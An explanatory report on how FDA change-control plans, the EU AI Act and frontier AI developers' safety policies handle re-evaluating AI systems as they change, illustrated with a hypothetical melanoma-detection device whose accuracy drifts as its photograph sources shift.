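In the US, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorizes many medical devices before they go on sale, and a significant change normally needs a new submission. Under a predetermined change control plan, the manufacturer can get certain future changes approved along with the device. *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025) reports that the FDA's final guidance, reissued in August 2025, also explains when a change still needs a new submission.

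The plan has three parts, as Vecchione summarizes in *FDA issues guidance on predetermined change control plan*: the planned modifications, the methods for developing and testing them, and an assessment of their impact. For example, a manufacturer might plan to retrain a skin-cancer detector every month and release each new version only if it finds at least 93% of the cancers in a test set.

The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) also recommends comparing the device after each planned change with the device as it was before any planned changes, and considering the changes' combined effect. This helps prevent the gradual decline over repeated updates that Feng studied. The guidance is nonbinding, but a manufacturer that wants to use a plan needs the FDA to authorize it.

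A change plan can rely entirely on tests of how the new version performs now, whereas SPIN's approval test concerns performance at a future date. If the manufacturer keeps testing on the same photographs while its patients change, every update could pass even as the service gets worse.

Manufacturers also have to report deaths, serious injuries and certain malfunctions after a device goes on sale. These reports can reveal a dramatic failure, but a slow rise in missed cancers may not stand out. On September 30, 2025, the FDA asked for public comment on how to measure the performance of AI devices in real use, including strategies for managing "performance drift" (Newberger, 2025, *Request for Comments*). In Compliance Magazine's *FDA Looks for Real-World Performance Data on AI-Enabled Medical Devices* lists the request's six topics, including what should trigger a response during monitoring.

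Covington's *FDA Requests Public Comment on Real-World Evaluation of AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2025) reports that the FDA considers ongoing, systematic monitoring increasingly relevant. The request for comment, which closed on December 1, 2025, does not require monitoring. Neither the request nor the guidance on change plans sets a general expiry date for approvals or requires a performance forecast with an uncertainty interval.

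### The developers' own schedules

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have written policies for catastrophic risks, such as a model helping someone build a biological weapon. These policies concern dangerous capabilities and the safeguards around them, so they offer little protection against an ordinary rise in wrong answers. Each company also makes the final decisions about its own models.

| Developer and version | Regular schedule | Triggers in between |
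|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, July 2026 | Risk Report every 3–6 months | A significantly more capable public model, or an internal model with significantly greater risks |
| OpenAI, April 2025 and May 2026 | Review of model reports at least every six months | New frontier models, major changes in deployment, or changes that raise capability or risk |
| Google DeepMind, 2025 | Regular tests, with no fixed interval | An exceptional increase in capability |

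Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) requires each Risk Report to assess the remaining risk and explain whether the benefits justify it. A report can describe the company's models as they were up to 30 days before publication. If the next one follows six months later, the public could be relying on information that is seven months old. The largest changes trigger earlier disclosure, but a change to a public model does so only if it makes the model more capable. An update that made the model less trustworthy but no more capable wouldn't trigger it.

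The six-month limit reflects how long good tests take more than how fast models change. Anthropic's first policy set a three-month interval for its tests. Anthropic (2026) says on its policy page that it once finished three days late, and then extended the interval to six months to avoid rushed tests. Unlike Zhang and Esposito, Anthropic doesn't derive its interval from a drift rate.

The same page describes an attempt to build a forecast into the rules. The first policy called for a safety buffer of six times further scaling, so that tests would give warning well before a model became dangerous. This buffer is a kind of horizon, measured in model scale instead of weeks. In October 2024, Anthropic admitted that its techniques couldn't confidently predict this buffer in one domain, so it had used rough predictions. It added that quantitative predictions might become necessary.

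Anthropic's current policy still uses expectations in one place. One way for a model to cross the threshold for automated research is for Anthropic to "observe or expect" a doubling in the pace of AI progress, plausibly because of that automation. But the policy doesn't require a prediction interval or an expiry date for a model's assessment. Anthropic also changes the policy often. It put five versions into effect between February 24 and July 8, 2026, including one that revised the rules for reports issued between the regular reporting dates.

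OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers new frontier models, as well as new features or other deployment changes that make an earlier assessment unreliable. In May 2026, OpenAI added its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which has sections on model reports and on updating the framework itself. According to Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises*, OpenAI considers at least every six months whether to update the reports for its most capable models, and must revise them if further training changes a model's capabilities or new integrations increase its risk.

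The six-month review comes from an EU code of practice for general-purpose models that Anthropic and Google have signed too. But considering an update doesn't necessarily mean rerunning all the tests. OpenAI's rules may also change soon. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported in August that the company was rewriting the Preparedness Framework after its Astra model came close to a critical threshold for hacking ability.

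Google DeepMind's first Frontier Safety Framework, from May 2024, set a goal of retesting models after every sixfold increase in effective computing power and every three months of fine-tuning. The February 2025 version replaced these intervals with a promise of regular testing and an "alert threshold", meant to give warning when a model might reach a dangerous capability before its next test. Setting the threshold requires a forecast of how fast capabilities could grow between tests, but the framework doesn't state a confidence level for that forecast. In September 2025, the company extended its safety reviews to some large internal deployments.

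OpenAI publishes forecasts of failure rates in some system cards, but its Preparedness Framework doesn't require them.

### One skin-cancer detector in its first year

Suppose a company makes an AI that looks for melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, in photographs of moles. It goes on sale in Germany and the US in September 2028, and the company retrains it every month. The detector is built on one of Anthropic's models, and it is approved for photographs from both skin clinics and family doctors.

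An AI system finds 95% of the melanomas in photographs from skin clinics but only 85% in those from family doctors, who take blurrier pictures. Family doctors' photographs account for 10% of the melanomas at launch and 60% a year later. Even if retraining leaves both detection rates unchanged, this shift lowers the overall rate from 94% to 89%.

In the fourth month, the company also moves the detector to a much more capable model that Anthropic has just released, which its change plans hadn't covered. If the rules of late 2026 still apply, this is what the year would involve:

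| Event | EU AI Act | FDA | Anthropic's policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Launch | Conformity assessment, declared accuracy and a monitoring plan | Evidence of safety and effectiveness, plus a change plan if the company wants one | No test of melanoma detection |
| Monthly retraining | No new assessment if the first one covered it | No new submission if each update follows the plan | Nothing |
| Unplanned switch of model | New assessment if the switch affects compliance | New submission if it could significantly affect safety or effectiveness | Separate analysis of the new model's catastrophic risks |
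| More photographs from family doctors | Monitoring, but no automatic reassessment | No automatic new submission | Nothing |
| End of the year | Certificate can last up to five years | No general expiry date | Two to four Risk Reports so far |

For a medical device, the amended EU Act also lets the Commission limit some requirements, including those in Article 15, where medical law already gives equivalent protection. So the company's duties in 2028 could be narrower than those in the table.

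The growing share of family doctors hurts the detector's performance most here, and none of the three regimes automatically requires a new assessment because of it. Whether anyone notices the decline depends on how the company monitors the detector. If the company learns of 50 confirmed melanomas a month, the difference between the first and last months' detection rates has a standard error of about 5.6 percentage points, so a true fall of 5 points could easily look like chance variation.

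Splitting the year's 600 melanomas by where the photographs came from would work much better. If the share from family doctors rises steadily, about 210 of the melanomas come from them and 390 from skin clinics. The 10-point gap between the two groups then has a standard error of 2.7 points, so it is strong evidence of a real difference. The company would also have to find out about the cancers its detector missed, and some of those patients may not get a diagnosis until months later, at another hospital. Article 72 requires the company to collect relevant data, but doesn't specify this comparison or how long to follow patients.
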